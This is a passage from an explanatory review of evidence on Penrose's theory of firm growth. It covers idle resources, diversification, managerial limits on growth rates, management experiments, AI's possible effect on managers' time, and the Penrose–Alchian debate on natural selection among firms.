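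A meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, selected 113 studies from 1,407 articles. These covered 38,815 firms and reported 612 correlations between a resource and growth. The meta-analysis classified each resource by whether it was versatile and by whether it met Barney's conditions. Versatile resources included cash, spare staff, general education, patents, research spending and a good overall reputation. The tenure of the chief executive and top managers also counted, because people who have worked together for years know more about what their firm can do. Training for one particular task, experience in one industry, total assets and number of employees did not count.

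Versatile resources had an average correlation with growth of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for other resources. Resources that met Barney's conditions had a correlation of 0.09 and those that didn't had 0.08, which is no real difference. All of these correlations are small. If resources and growth both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means that about 53 or 54 of every 100 firms with an above-average amount of the resource also grow faster than average, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

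The difference between versatile and other resources remained when Nason and Wiklund accounted for how the studies were done, and when they dropped the resources that were hardest to classify. But it may partly result from how they defined the categories. Their non-versatile group included total assets and number of employees, which measure firm size. Large firms often grow more slowly in percentage terms than small ones, so including these measures could lower the group's average for reasons unrelated to versatility.

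If versatile resources were mainly a sign that a firm was doing well, they should go with higher profits as well as faster growth. Nason and Wiklund found no significant relationship between versatility and measures of performance other than growth, such as profitability, though they did find one for Barney's resources. This makes it less likely that good prospects explain the link between versatility and growth. But the result fits Penrose's theory less well than it first appears, because her firms expand to make profits, while the managers in Marris's theory would be content to grow without them. The analysis of these other measures used only 212 correlations, so it may have missed a modest effect on profits.

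It is also unclear whether the versatile resources were unused. In Penrose's broad sense, nearly all of them were, since a resource with twenty possible uses is almost never put to all twenty at once. But when Nason and Wiklund looked at slack alone, its 37 correlations with growth averaged 0.058, which they couldn't distinguish statistically from zero. Versatile resources also weren't linked significantly more strongly to growth in samples of firms with more slack, although only nine studies had comparable measures. Research spending did seem to make a difference. Versatile resources had a correlation with growth of 0.10 in samples of firms that spent more on research, and about zero in the others. Nason and Wiklund take this as some support for Penrose's view that a firm has to learn what its resources can do before it can use them.

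This favours Penrose over Barney as a guide to growth, as we would expect if Barney's conditions explain profits and not expansion. It doesn't help much in choosing between Penrose and Teece. On Teece's account, resources that are easy to sell shouldn't push a firm to expand, because it could sell them instead. But Nason and Wiklund counted a resource as versatile whether other firms could use it or only its owner could, and they did not report separate results for the two groups. They did find that hard-to-imitate resources had slightly weaker correlations with growth. Teece's account would lead us to expect the opposite, since whatever makes a resource hard to copy often makes it hard to sell too, but the difference was too small to make much of.

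A larger and more recent meta-analysis, *Is knowledge really the most important strategic resource?* (Bergh, D'Oria and colleagues, 2025), combines 348 samples and includes growth among its measures of performance. But it examines whether knowledge matters more than other strategic resources, so it was also not designed to study idle resources.

### Spare staff and spare money

Studies that measure spare resources directly suggest that their effect on growth depends on which resources are spare and how the firm is trying to grow. Mishina, Pollock and Porac (2004), in *Are more resources always better for growth?*, studied short-term revenue growth in 112 manufacturing firms. Firms that were adding products generally grew more slowly than firms that weren't, which fits Penrose's point that new activities take up managers' time. Spare money reduced this disadvantage.

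Spare staff seem to differ from spare cash. Lecuona and Reitzig, who studied how spare staff affect profitability, describe Mishina and colleagues as arguing that people's knowledge is closely tied to the setting where they learned it, so a firm does best to use spare staff for growth that builds on what it already knows. The explosives company can use its spare cash to buy a hotel, but its spare chemists won't be much help in running one. Penrose's theory depends on this difference, which explains why the spare time of managers and specialists gives growth a direction while money doesn't.

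Bradley and colleagues studied money in more detail, using 1,076 Swedish firms from a sample of businesses with 10 to 249 employees. They sent the chief executives a questionnaire about how they managed their firms, took each firm's financial slack from its accounts for the year before, and measured its sales growth over the following years. They defined financial slack as cash, inventory and money owed by customers, minus bills and other short-term expenses, so even goods a firm can't sell count as slack.

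Firms with more financial slack went on to add more sales. Size, age, industry, past profits and the other controls explained 3.5% of the variation in growth, and adding slack raised this to 48.7%. Very few factors in research on firm growth explain that much, and the result is probably due in good part to measuring both slack and growth in money rather than percentages. If three soap makers have sales of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million, and each has slack worth 10% of its sales and grows by 5%, slack in money predicts growth in money perfectly because the bigger firms have more of both, even though all three have the same slack and growth in percentage terms.

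Bradley and colleagues avoided percentages because dividing both slack and growth by sales would itself have created a false relationship. They allowed for size separately, using each firm's fixed assets. But fixed assets had almost no correlation with slack in their data (0.003), so this can't have removed much of the effect of size. The results were similar when they used the number of employees instead, and when they compared each firm's slack with the average for its industry. Firms with more spare money probably did grow more, but the strength of the effect is doubtful. Nason and Wiklund also found, across many studies, that resources are less closely related to percentage or relative growth than to absolute growth.

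The Swedish study used a questionnaire to score each firm on six aspects of management, such as whether managers started from opportunities or from the resources they already controlled, and whether the culture encouraged experiment. Firms with more slack were less entrepreneurial on five of the six. Three of those five also predicted growth, so slack did some harm to growth by making managers more cautious. Hicks's argument about the quiet life would predict this, as would Cyert and March's theory, more or less.

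The harm was tiny, though. In the study's units, the effect of slack on growth was 0.599 before counting its effect on management and 0.597 afterwards, so complacency reduced the benefit by about a third of 1%. The main effect is probably exaggerated, which would make the harm from complacency proportionally larger, but that harm would still have to be many times greater to cancel the benefit of the money.

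The questionnaire also measured something close to enterprise before the growth took place, as a fair test of Penrose's theory requires. Firms with a more experimental culture grew more, as she would expect. However, another of the three aspects of management that predicted growth was whether the firm aimed for rapid or steady growth, which is not what Penrose meant by enterprise.

Bradley and colleagues also found that firms with more financial slack put more emphasis on finding new customers abroad, and less on combining their existing resources to improve their products. Firms with plenty of money seem to have been less interested in new combinations like putting the chemist to work on lacquers. The strongest result linking slack to growth is therefore about money, the resource that matters least in Penrose's theory. She thought money seldom held an established firm back, and Jensen or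 Marris could explain growth paid for with spare cash at least as easily as she could.

### What low market values show

In *Diversification, Ricardian Rents, and Tobin's q*, Montgomery and Wernerfelt (1988) used the stock market to test the theory that firms diversify because they have excess capacity that they can't sell well. They reasoned that, if the theory is right, the firms that diversify most widely should earn the lowest average return on their special resources.

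Suppose an explosives company's knowledge of cellulose would earn 90 in lacquers, 60 in photographic film and 30 in food gums, and that each field can employ only one team of chemists. A company with one spare team enters lacquers and earns 90. A company with three spare teams enters all three fields and earns 180, an average of 60 per team. The second company is right to enter film and gums, but its average is lower because it has moved further from the best use of its knowledge. The kind of resource also matters. A very specialized skill may earn a great deal in one or two fields, while a more general one earns a little in many, so a firm with a general skill will tend to enter more fields and earn less in each.

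Montgomery and Wernerfelt measured these returns with Tobin's q, the market value of a firm divided by the cost of replacing its assets. They found lower q among more widely diversified firms, as their theory predicted.

Other theories predict the same thing. *Tobin's Q, Corporate Diversification and Firm Performance* found that diversified American firms had lower values of q throughout the 1980s and were worth less than equivalent portfolios of specialized firms. Firms that were adding new lines of business also had lower values than firms that weren't. The paper's explanation is that firms diversify when they run out of opportunities in their existing businesses. This fits Levinthal and Wu's point that a shrinking market frees capacity, but it also fits Jensen's argument that managers spend cash on poor projects when they have no good ones left. We therefore can't tell from low market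 values whether a firm diversified to use its resources or to give its managers something to run.

In 1991 Sayan Chatterjee and Wernerfelt compared the resources that firms had to spare with the kind of diversification they chose. Broadly, firms with spare physical capacity or most kinds of spare knowledge tended to move into related businesses, while firms with spare cash they had generated themselves tended to move into unrelated ones. If so, Penrose was right about staff and plant, and Jensen was right about cash. Staff and plant have a limited range of uses, so they lead a firm to certain fields, while managers can spend cash on any business they like. This also fits the lawsuit winners, whose old businesses had mostly closed and who had a great deal of money.

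### When are two industries related?

Early studies often judged how closely two businesses were related by whether official statistics put them in the same group, which is a poor guide to shared resources. The American classification long grouped soap with synthetic detergents and left candles among miscellaneous manufactures, though a soap maker who knows tallow is much nearer to making candles than petrochemicals. Farjoun argued in 1998 that the choice of measure directly affects which firms count as related diversifiers, and that this may be why studies disagreed about whether related diversification pays.

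Neffke and Henning (2013), in *Skill relatedness and firm diversification*, used the movement of workers between industries to measure how closely the industries are related in skills. If many people leave one industry for another, the two probably need similar skills. Large industries exchange more workers than small ones, so the measure compares the number of movers with the number we would expect from the industries' sizes. As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 people leave the explosives industry in a year, and lacquer makers do 2% of all hiring. We would expect about 20 of them to go into lacquers. If 80 do, the flow is four times what we would expect, and the two industries are closely related in skills.

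Neffke and Henning found that firms were far more likely to enter industries that shared skills with their main business than industries that did not. Shared skills also predicted which industries firms entered better than official classifications or supply links did. This is the best evidence for Penrose's claim about the direction of growth, because she thought that the services of people steer a firm's growth more than those of machines. Managers who merely wanted a larger firm would have no reason to favour industries that use their staff's skills, unless they thought acquisitions there were more likely to succeed.

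The result separates Penrose from Baumol and Marris better than it separates her from Teece, who would also expect firms to use their know-how in related industries. Entering a related industry may be the only way a firm can earn anything from what its workers learned on the job. If an explosives company lets a chemist leave for a lacquer maker, it saves a salary but gets nothing for the chemist's knowledge. The company may therefore have a reason to enter lacquers even if workers move easily between the two industries, although on a simple reading of Teece, a working market for their skills gives it less reason to do so.

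The study also does not show that the skills were idle. Even if its staff had no spare time, a firm might enter lacquers because demand is booming, and choose lacquers over hairdressing because it knows cellulose. Skills could then determine the direction of growth while something else, such as demand, caused it.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a firm that plans to enter an industry may start to prepare for it. A bag maker planning to make shoes might first hire shoemakers or buy new kinds of leather, and its resources would then appear to predict the move. Boehm, Dhingra and Morrow dealt with this problem in *The Comparative Advantage of Firms* (2022), a study of Indian manufacturers. They measured how similar a firm's mix of materials was to the mix used in each industry it might enter. As a rough illustration, if a bag maker spends 60% of its materials budget on leather,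 20% on thread and 20% on metal fittings, and shoe makers spend 50% on leather, 20% on thread and 30% on rubber, the two budgets overlap by 70%. An umbrella maker that spends half its budget on cloth and half on metal would overlap with the bag maker by only 20%.

Firms were more likely to enter industries whose materials resembled their own. Since firms might have changed their materials to prepare for entry, Boehm and colleagues used a policy change to find out which came first. India removed rules that had restricted entry into the markets for some materials according to firm size. After the reform, firms became more likely to enter industries that used materials similar to their own. Advance preparation can't easily explain this result, because firms didn't choose the date of the reform and the study compared industries with the firms' original mix of materials.

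Sharing materials had a modest effect, making a firm about 5% more likely on average to produce in an industry, and up to 15% more likely in an earlier version of the paper. Boehm and colleagues trace the idea that diversification drives firms' growth back to an article that Penrose published in 1955, but their evidence concerns materials, which a firm buys as it needs them. A bag maker's spare resource might instead be its knowledge of leather, such as which tanner is reliable and how a hide will behave when cut. The reform made good leather easier to get, which made this knowledge more useful for making shoes, but we can't tell from the study whether anyone at the bag maker had been looking for another use for it.

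## Does managers' time limit the rate of growth?

Penrose thought a firm's growth rate depended on how much time its experienced managers had. Accounts don't record that time, so most researchers have looked for evidence of the limit in growth figures. If she was right, a soap maker that grows by 30% in one year should grow more slowly the next, because its managers will spend much of that year dealing with the consequences. The usual test is therefore whether fast growth in one period predicts slower growth in the next.

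T. Y. Shen tested this in 1970 with data on manufacturing plants and found that those that had grown quickly tended to slow down afterwards. Tan and Mahoney reviewed the few studies from the next 35 years in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (2007) and called the evidence "supportive, but not robust". Their earlier paper, *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005), found that among Japanese companies that had entered American industries, fast growth led to slower growth later in industries with a lot of tacit knowledge, extensive globalization and strong unions. Managers in such industries have more to explain, coordinate and negotiate, so a shortage of their time should show up there first.

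Other studies compare firms that have more managerial time with firms that have less. American firms that franchised their outlets grew faster than firms that ran the outlets themselves, according to two studies that Tan and Mahoney cite. Franchisees manage their own outlets, which saves the parent's managers time, but they also put up their own money, so the parent may have grown faster because it needed less capital. Japanese parents that sent more expatriates to a new American business were more likely to grow quickly there in successive periods. But a parent that plans to grow quickly has good reason to send more expatriates.

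*Managerial services and complexity in a firm's expansion process* (Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte, 2012) followed 91 German firms through 5,848 expansion steps between 1985 and 2007. Firms grew faster after their top management team had grown and when its members had worked together for longer. They grew more slowly after entering unfamiliar product markets or culturally distant countries. Penrose would expect all of this, but the same doubt applies, because a board that intends to expand will often hire executives beforehand. In Taiwan, *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?* (Chen, Kang and Butler, 2018) found that manufacturers were more likely to slow down after fast growth if their top managers had similar educations, functions and lengths of service.

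The test also has a logical problem. A firm slows down after growing fast if its managers took on too much, but managers who understand the limit would try to avoid that. In the earlier formula for the cost of growing quickly, a firm that wants to be 21% larger saves money by growing 10% a year for two years rather than 21% in one. Its growth this year then predicts more growth next year, not less. The managerial limit can therefore produce either pattern, depending on how well managers foresee it. The economist Paul Geroski doubted that the costs of expanding were high, because he thought they had little visible effect on companies' growth rates. Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, report his view but expected to find a slowdown after fast growth.

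### Sweden and the Netherlands

The two largest tests use official records of firms' employees. Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues (2011), in *Organic and Acquisitive Growth*, studied 11,525 Swedish firms from 1987 to 1996. Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, repeated the study with Dutch firms. Their abstract reports 128,368 firms for 2011 to 2016, but the text and the main regressions cover 144,705 firms for 2011 to 2019.

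Both studies separate the people a firm hires from those who join when it buys another company, and both estimate an equation of this form:

own growth this year = a + b × own growth last year + c × acquired growth last year + other factors

The other factors include the firm's size, age, industry and ownership. Each firm has its own value of a, which economists call a *firm fixed effect*, so the equation compares a firm's growth with its own usual growth, not with the growth of other firms. If b is −0.44, a firm that grew 10 percentage points faster than usual last year will grow 4.4 points slower than usual this year.

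| | Sweden | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in a typical firm | 42 | 13 |
| Effect of last year's own growth (b) | −0.096 | −0.440 |
| Effect of last year's acquisitions (c) | +0.092 | −0.013 |

Both studies found that a firm's own growth slows its later growth, with an effect more than four times as large in the Netherlands as in Sweden. Their results on acquisitions differ. Penrose expected an acquisition to add managers but also to take up the time of the buyer's own managers. In Sweden, the added managers apparently more than made up for the lost time within a year. In the Netherlands this took longer, since acquisitions were associated with faster growth two to four years later.

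The Dutch study measures an acquisition by the logarithm of the number of people acquired, which makes the effects look smaller than they are. By rough calculation, a typical purchase in the data brought in about five people. In the regression that covers four years of history, a purchase of that size had almost no effect on the buyer's own growth a year later, but added roughly 3 percentage points to that growth after two years, 2 after three and 1 after four. Profits rose faster only in the fourth year.

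Lucini-Paioni and colleagues suggest that their Dutch firms did worse at first because they were smaller and younger and more often bought businesses and hired at the same time. In 89% of the years in which a Dutch firm bought another business, it also grew by hiring, compared with 42% in Sweden. This explanation is plausible, but size and age don't explain the whole reversal. The immediate effect of acquisitions was −0.010 among Dutch firms with 11 or more employees and −0.007 among the older half. Both effects are small but negative, whereas the Swedish effect was positive.

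They also conclude that moderately related acquisitions help most, but the evidence is thin. Two years after a purchase, the effect was 0.021 for moderately related businesses and 0.019 for closely related ones, and the margin of error on each figure is several times the difference between them.

### Slowdowns that random growth would produce

Comparing a firm's growth with its own average over only a few years makes the firm seem to slow down after a good year, even if chance decided which year was good. Any year above the average has to be balanced by years below it. If a firm grows by 12% in one year and doesn't grow in the three others, its average is 3%, so the good year is 9 points above average and each of the others is 3 points below.

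Stephen Nickell worked out the size of this bias in 1981. If growth is purely random, an equation with fixed effects will estimate b at about −1/T, where T is the number of usable years for each firm. The bias is tiny with hundreds of years but large with four or five, and adding more firms does not reduce it.

The Swedish data contain 103,136 firm-years, or about nine per firm. By a rough calculation that neither study reports, random growth would then give a b of about −0.11. A second tabulation of the same data contains only 56,811 firm-years, or about five per firm, which would give −0.20. The actual estimate was −0.096, so by this comparison the Swedish firms slowed down no more than they would have with random growth.

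With 4.2 years of data per firm, random growth would give an estimate of about −0.24, a little over half of the −0.440 that the Dutch study found. But the pattern across groups of Dutch firms looks suspicious.

| Dutch firms | Years per firm | Estimated b | What random growth would give (−1/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger half | 5.8 | −0.299 | −0.17 |
| Older half | 4.8 | −0.434 | −0.21 |
| All | 4.2 | −0.440 | −0.24 |
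| Smaller half | 2.8 | −0.498 | −0.35 |
| Younger half | 2.8 | −0.539 | −0.36 |

The fewer years of data a group has per firm, the stronger its apparent slowdown. Penrose's theory could also explain this, since small and young firms have few experienced managers and should reach the limit sooner. Both explanations predict the same ranking, so the table can't distinguish between them.

Economists have known how to avoid the bias since at least the early 1990s, for instance by using growth from earlier years to isolate the part of last year's growth that the averaging doesn't distort. The Dutch study instead uses ordinary fixed-effects regression, and describes its specification as the same as the Swedish one. Its notes cover tests that favour fixed effects and a formula for adding up effects over several years, but no correction for the bias. The study does allow for the possibility that failing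 firms drop out of the records, which is a separate problem.

The −1/T rule is only approximate here because it applies to an equation whose only variable is last year's growth. Both studies also hold the firm's size last year constant, which changes the expected bias considerably. Suppose firms' sizes drift at random, so that fast growth never causes a slowdown. If last year's size means size at the start of that year, a similar calculation gives a b of about −0.57 with four usable years per firm and −0.47 with five, so random growth could account for the entire Dutch estimate. If it means size at the end of that year, the calculation gives about +0.07, and this bias would be unlikely to explain the Dutch slowdown. The Dutch study defines size as the number of employees, which doesn't settle which of the two meanings applies.

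Temporary changes in firms' sizes would also look like a managerial limit. A firm of 13 people that hires three extra workers in December and lets them go in the spring will record growth of over 20% one year and shrink the next, even if no manager is overstretched. If all changes in size were temporary, last year's growth would have a coefficient of −0.5 even without fixed effects. Such changes matter more in small firms, which may partly explain why the Dutch estimate is so much larger than the Swedish one.

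The choice of firms adds another bias. Both studies dropped surviving firms that had fewer than 20 employees in the final year. A firm that began with 12 people and didn't grow early on stays in the data only if it grew later, so slow growth appears to lead to fast growth. The 2007 version of the Swedish study kept only the 6,433 firms that had grown over the whole period. Penrose said her theory was about growing firms, but choosing firms by how they turned out makes it harder to learn what caused their growth.

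Research that was not designed to test Penrose's theory often finds that growth is close to random. In a 2013 study, Alex Coad and colleagues modelled the growth of new British firms as random, like a gambler's winnings. The model fit fairly well, although firms that had started larger or already grown were more likely to survive. In an earlier study of French manufacturers, Coad found that growth in one year tended to reverse in the next among small firms and to continue among large ones. One would not expect this difference if a managerial limit applied to all firms, unless large firms are better at spreading their growth over several years.

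Even if the slowdown is real, managers' time may not be the cause. Lockett and colleagues argued that a firm uses up its easiest opportunities first, and that its staff then keep searching close to what they already know. They considered this arguably a more important reason for slower growth than the cost of training new people. A soap maker that has already sold to every shop in town will slow down even if its managers are idle. Growth figures alone can't be used to tell whether a firm lacks managers or customers, and people at Hercules disagreed about that same question in the 1950s.

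### What happens after the pause

A slowdown would support only half of Penrose's argument. Managers' time should also become free again once a new business is running smoothly, so growth should recover after the slowdown.

The Dutch study covers enough years to look for a later positive effect. The effect of a firm's growth on its own later growth was −0.466 after one year, −0.130 after two, −0.092 after three and −0.051 after four, so it weakened but stayed negative. Firms that had grown by at least 20% a year for three years in a row, which should include many of the most enterprising, show the same pattern.

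The bias that exaggerates the slowdown would also hide a recovery, since a firm that grows very fast in one year must, on average, grow more slowly than its own mean in the others. These regressions have fewer than four usable years per firm, so a modest recovery could well have occurred without showing up in them. They also don't measure unused services, so they can't show whether a firm's managers had time to spare by the third year. The result doesn't support the idea that growth renews the capacity for further growth, but it is only weak evidence against it.

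Growth does speed up some time after an acquisition, which resembles Penrose's cycle of absorbing and then expanding. The cause may be that the buyer's managers have regained their time, or that the purchase brought products and customers that would have helped the firm grow regardless. Firms also choose when to buy. An owner who expects demand to rise over the next few years has a reason to buy a competitor now, and the later growth may come from that demand.

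### Giving firms more management

The ideal test of whether a shortage of management holds firms back would be to give more management to randomly chosen firms. Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues ran an experiment close to this in India and published the results in 2013. They worked with 17 textile firms near Mumbai, eleven of which received five months of free help from an international consulting firm. The consultants spent one month on diagnosis and four months helping managers track faults, maintain looms and control yarn stocks. The other six firms received only the diagnosis.

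In the first year, productivity rose by 17% in the plants that received full help. Within three years, the firms that owned them had opened more plants than the comparison firms. The result on new plants matters most here, because nobody had offered these firms new customers or machines. Better records also let the owners leave more decisions to their plant managers, which freed some of the owners' time.

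The study also found that these firms had been limited because their owners gave senior jobs only to family members, usually men. Owners did this partly because the courts offered little protection against a manager who stole. The number of male relatives available predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did. This limit is managerial, but it differs somewhat from Penrose's, which comes from the time newcomers need to learn the firm. The Indian owners seem to have doubted outsiders' honesty, which extra training would not have solved.

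Bloom and his colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment. The plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still better run and more productive than the others. When the researchers asked why the practices had lapsed, two common answers were that a manager had left and that the directors lacked time. Both fit Penrose's theory. If running a firm depends on particular people's experience of it, the firm loses some of its ability to run itself when they leave.

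The sample of 17 firms was small, and the firms had a lot of room to improve. A larger experiment in Mexico had broadly similar results. Miriam Bruhn, Dean Karlan and Antoinette Schoar offered a year of subsidized consulting to 150 of 432 small and medium-sized businesses. Five years later, the businesses offered consulting employed about 57% more people than the comparison group.

The consultants in both experiments brought knowledge, so the firms may have grown because their managers knew more, not because they had more time. In the 1950s, an American programme in Italy gave some firms management training and others new machines, but an unexpected budget cut left a group of eligible firms with neither. Michela Giorcelli compared the firms that received help with those that missed out. Firms whose managers had trained in the United States had higher sales and employment for at least 15 years,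 while the benefit of new machines wore off sooner. This supports Penrose's view that management matters more than plant for continued growth, though it again concerns managers' skill and not their spare time.

An experiment in Nigeria fits Penrose's theory less well. Stephen Anderson and David McKenzie compared several ways of strengthening small firms, including training the owner and paying for specialists in marketing and finance. Firms that brought in specialists did better than firms whose owners received training, and at least as well as firms that received consulting, which cost twice as much. Small firms can apparently buy some managerial services ready-made. Penrose could reply that an outsider can keep a firm's books almost at once, but deciding which business to enter next requires someone who knows the firm. Her limit would then apply to fewer tasks than the word "management"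 suggests, and would matter less to a firm whose growth depends mainly on better marketing.

These experiments and the Indian result on new plants are better evidence that management can hold firms back than the growth figures are. The experiments don't show how much of the constraint comes from the need for experience in the particular firm, which a newcomer doesn't have.

### AI as a saver of managers' time

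If managers' time limits growth, a technology that saves it should let firms grow faster. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues suggest that artificial intelligence (AI) could have this effect, because they expect it to help managers solve problems and coordinate people. So far, the work on this consists mostly of models.

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models a manager who spends a fixed share of working time on each person in the team. AI reduces the routine part of that time, such as passing on information, but not the time needed for decisions with serious consequences, which Farach calls a floor. Suppose each person takes up 10% of a manager's time, so one manager can handle ten people, and the floor is 2%. As AI improves, the team can approach but not exceed 50 people, and a firm of 1,000 workers would need two layers of managers instead of three. Without a floor,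 the team could grow indefinitely. Farach assumes the floors and does not measure them, and says it is unknown whether real firms have them in this form.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate how good workers are at their tasks from how well they coordinate. In their example, the best size of a firm is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

where y measures coordination. At y = 0.75, a typical value for the people in the example, the best size is 6 workers. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. If y reaches 1, a larger firm is always more productive per worker and there is no best size. Being better at the tasks themselves raises output but leaves the best size where it is. AI that writes excellent code but coordinates badly would therefore not produce larger firms in this model, and might produce smaller ones, since one manager with AI tools could do the work of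 several people. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios and not forecasts, and they think that current AI systems still coordinate fairly poorly.

Both models describe how many people a firm or a manager can handle. This is closer to the old question of a firm's best size than to Penrose's question about its rate of growth. Neither model includes the time managers spend planning an expansion or training newcomers. In the example of the management team with 100 working days, if AI halved the time needed to run each unit, from 0.8 of a day to 0.4, the firm would stop growing at 250 units instead of 125. It would grow faster for a while, but the saving alone would not keep it growing.

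Farach cites a 2025 study by Michael Ewens and Xavier Giroud of more than 3,100 American public firms, which found that firms had fewer layers of management after adopting AI. A 2023 study by Tania Babina and colleagues found a smaller share of middle and senior employees in firms that had invested in AI. Fewer layers may mean that each manager can handle more people, but a firm may also remove managers to cut costs, which would leave it with no more spare managerial time than before, and perhaps less. Imas and colleagues observe in passing, without testing it, that demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work is steady or rising. We would expect this if AI had not yet removed the shortage that Penrose described.

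The most direct evidence about working time comes from an experiment that Eleanor Dillon and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave about half of more than 6,000 office workers an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Regular users spent around three fewer hours a week on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. The assistant saved time on work that people could reorganize on their own, but not on work that several people had to change together. Most participants were not senior managers, and the trial of this early tool lasted only six months. But training newcomers, which limits growth in Penrose's theory, is mostly work that several people have to change together.

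## Does a firm have to want growth?

The shortage of managers' time explains why firms don't grow faster, but not why managers with spare time would use it for expansion. Penrose called unused services an incentive to expand "for the enterprising firm", and she made definite assumptions about what such a firm is after. Alfred Chandler cited her in 1977 for a less guarded claim, that the uneven use of a large company's units "provided constant pressure for the growth of the firm" (quoted by Langlois). His wording makes it sound as if spare capacity leads to growth by itself.

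### Profit for the firm

One of Penrose's assumptions, that firms aim to make a profit, is part of her definition of the firm. In a passage that Pattit and colleagues quote, she says that firms exist to make things or provide services and to sell them "at a profit". A monastery is therefore not a firm in her sense, and her theory can't be used to predict whether the monks will fill an empty wing.

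Penrose assumed that managers pursue long-run profit as best they can under uncertainty. She thought they want it more for the firm than for its shareholders, so they pay enough in dividends to keep investors content and put the rest back into the business to earn more. Such a firm can keep raising its total profit only by expanding, so she concluded that it makes no difference whether we call its goal growth or long-run profit. She ruled out only expansion that loses money.

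Treating profit and growth as equivalent goals is convenient, but it allows some preference for size. Suppose the soap maker has 1 million to invest. A candle factory would earn 4% a year, and shareholders could earn 7% elsewhere. Managers who want profit for the firm would build the factory because it adds 40,000 a year to the firm's profit, even though shareholders could earn 70,000 elsewhere. Marris's managers, who want growth for its own sake, would build it too.

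The soap maker's empty warehouse is a clearer example. Filling it with candles earns 2,000 a week without a new building. Managers who care only about their shareholders would do this as readily as managers who want a bigger firm. So unused services can make a firm grow even if nobody in it prefers size to profit. Penrose needs the assumption about reinvestment to explain why the firm keeps growing once the warehouse is full.

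### Firms are not organisms

In a 1952 article, *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*, Penrose had already argued that growth comes from people's decisions. She criticized three comparisons between firms and living things. In the first, firms have a life cycle, and grow and age like Marshall's trees. In the second, from the economist Kenneth Boulding, a firm restores its usual balance of cash, stocks and equipment much as a body restores its temperature. The third compares competition to natural selection.

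Her main objection was that all three leave out what people are trying to do. Directors choose whether to open a second plant, while a sapling grows into an oak without choosing to. Penrose thought it "downright obscurantism" to treat a firm's growth as the unfolding of its genetic nature. As Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she accepted analogies used only to enliven dull writing. In her view, an analogy meant to explain something has to compare things that work alike, and firms and organisms don't.

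Penrose kept one idea from the "biological economists", as she called them. In a 1955 article, she agreed that "a predisposition to grow is inherent in the very nature of firms", but she argued that growth itself depends on human motives, usually the businessman's search for profits.

Penrose also had a political objection. If growth is natural, nobody is responsible for it, and she complained of the "aura of 'naturalness'" that biology lent to big business. In a footnote she quoted a Rockefeller who had compared the growth of a large business to breeding a rose by sacrificing the early buds around it. Levallois connects this concern with the anti-communist investigations of the time. Penrose became secretary of a fund to defend Owen Lattimore, a colleague at Johns Hopkins whom Senator Joseph McCarthy had accused of spying. But the fund dates from 1953, after the article, and Levallois says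 there is no direct evidence that politics dictated her view. Her argument about motives doesn't depend on her politics.

### Alchian's case for survival without purpose

Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the comparison with natural selection in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that nobody can maximize profit under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible results, but that profitable firms still survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their owners intended.

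Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, though no traveller planned anything. The drivers on that road will look wise, and if someone moves the petrol to another road, different drivers will look wise.

Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose one soap maker employs 100 people and spends 1,000 a week on machines, while another employs 60 and spends 1,400. At a weekly wage of 10, each has costs of 2,000 a week. If the wage rises to 15, the first firm's costs rise to 2,500 and the second's to 2,300. If each firm sells its soap for 2,400 a week, the first one closes. Neither owner changed anything, and both would truthfully say in a survey that they don't adjust their workforce to wages, but the average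 number of people a soap maker employs has fallen from 80 to 60.

Spare capacity could work in the same way. If the price of soap falls until only firms that also make candles can pay their rent, every surviving soap maker will be using its empty space. A visitor would think the owners were enterprising, though one of them may have started making candles only to give a relative a job.

Alchian expected real businesspeople to copy firms that had done well and to learn by trial and error, not to behave at random. He remarked that bad imitators sometimes innovate by accident. He claimed that motive and foresight are sufficient to produce the pattern but not necessary. In 1953 Milton Friedman used this argument to defend economists who assume that firms maximize profit. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each were seeking the most sunlight.

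### Where does the competition come from?

Alchian and Penrose argued the point further in 1953. He said that his references to biology were merely expository, and she answered by quoting his own statement that his approach "embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection". Alchian has the stronger case, since his argument works without any biology. In one of his examples, a few coin-tossers in a large enough crowd stay ahead for years by luck alone. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) traces his concern with uncertainty to his work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

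Penrose's rejoinder contained a stronger objection, which Garcia Gojon (2023) describes in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*. Selection gives the results economists expect only if competition is intense, as Alchian assumed it is. Penrose argued that this assumption is unreasonable in a model where firms act at random. In the Chicago example, the petrol stations are there whatever the drivers do, but in a market, the price that ruins a wasteful soap maker comes from other soap makers trying to sell more. If none of them cared about profit, they might all go on charging a comfortable price, and the wasteful firm would survive.

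Alchian had compared competition among firms to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. But unlike a slow runner, who loses only the prize, a badly run firm can be driven out of business, and this happens only if better firms expand and take its customers. Selection among firms therefore cannot start until some firms grow.

Firms in Garcia Gojon's own model have no such drive. Two firms each pick one of nine combinations of materials and products at random. If a firm loses money, another replaces it and picks at random, while a firm that covers its costs keeps its combination. The two firms end up with the most profitable arrangement 16% of the time, make smaller profits 52% of the time and break even 32% of the time. Garcia Gojon argues that this refutes Alchian, which seems too strong, because Alchian said explicitly that survivors need not make the largest possible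 profit. The model does support Penrose, however. Its break-even firms last forever because they don't seek higher profits and nobody enters to compete with them.

A defender of Alchian could reply that selection requires only that some firms expand, whether or not they have a reason to. Suppose there are 100 soap makers of equal size, each following one of three habits that it never reconsiders.

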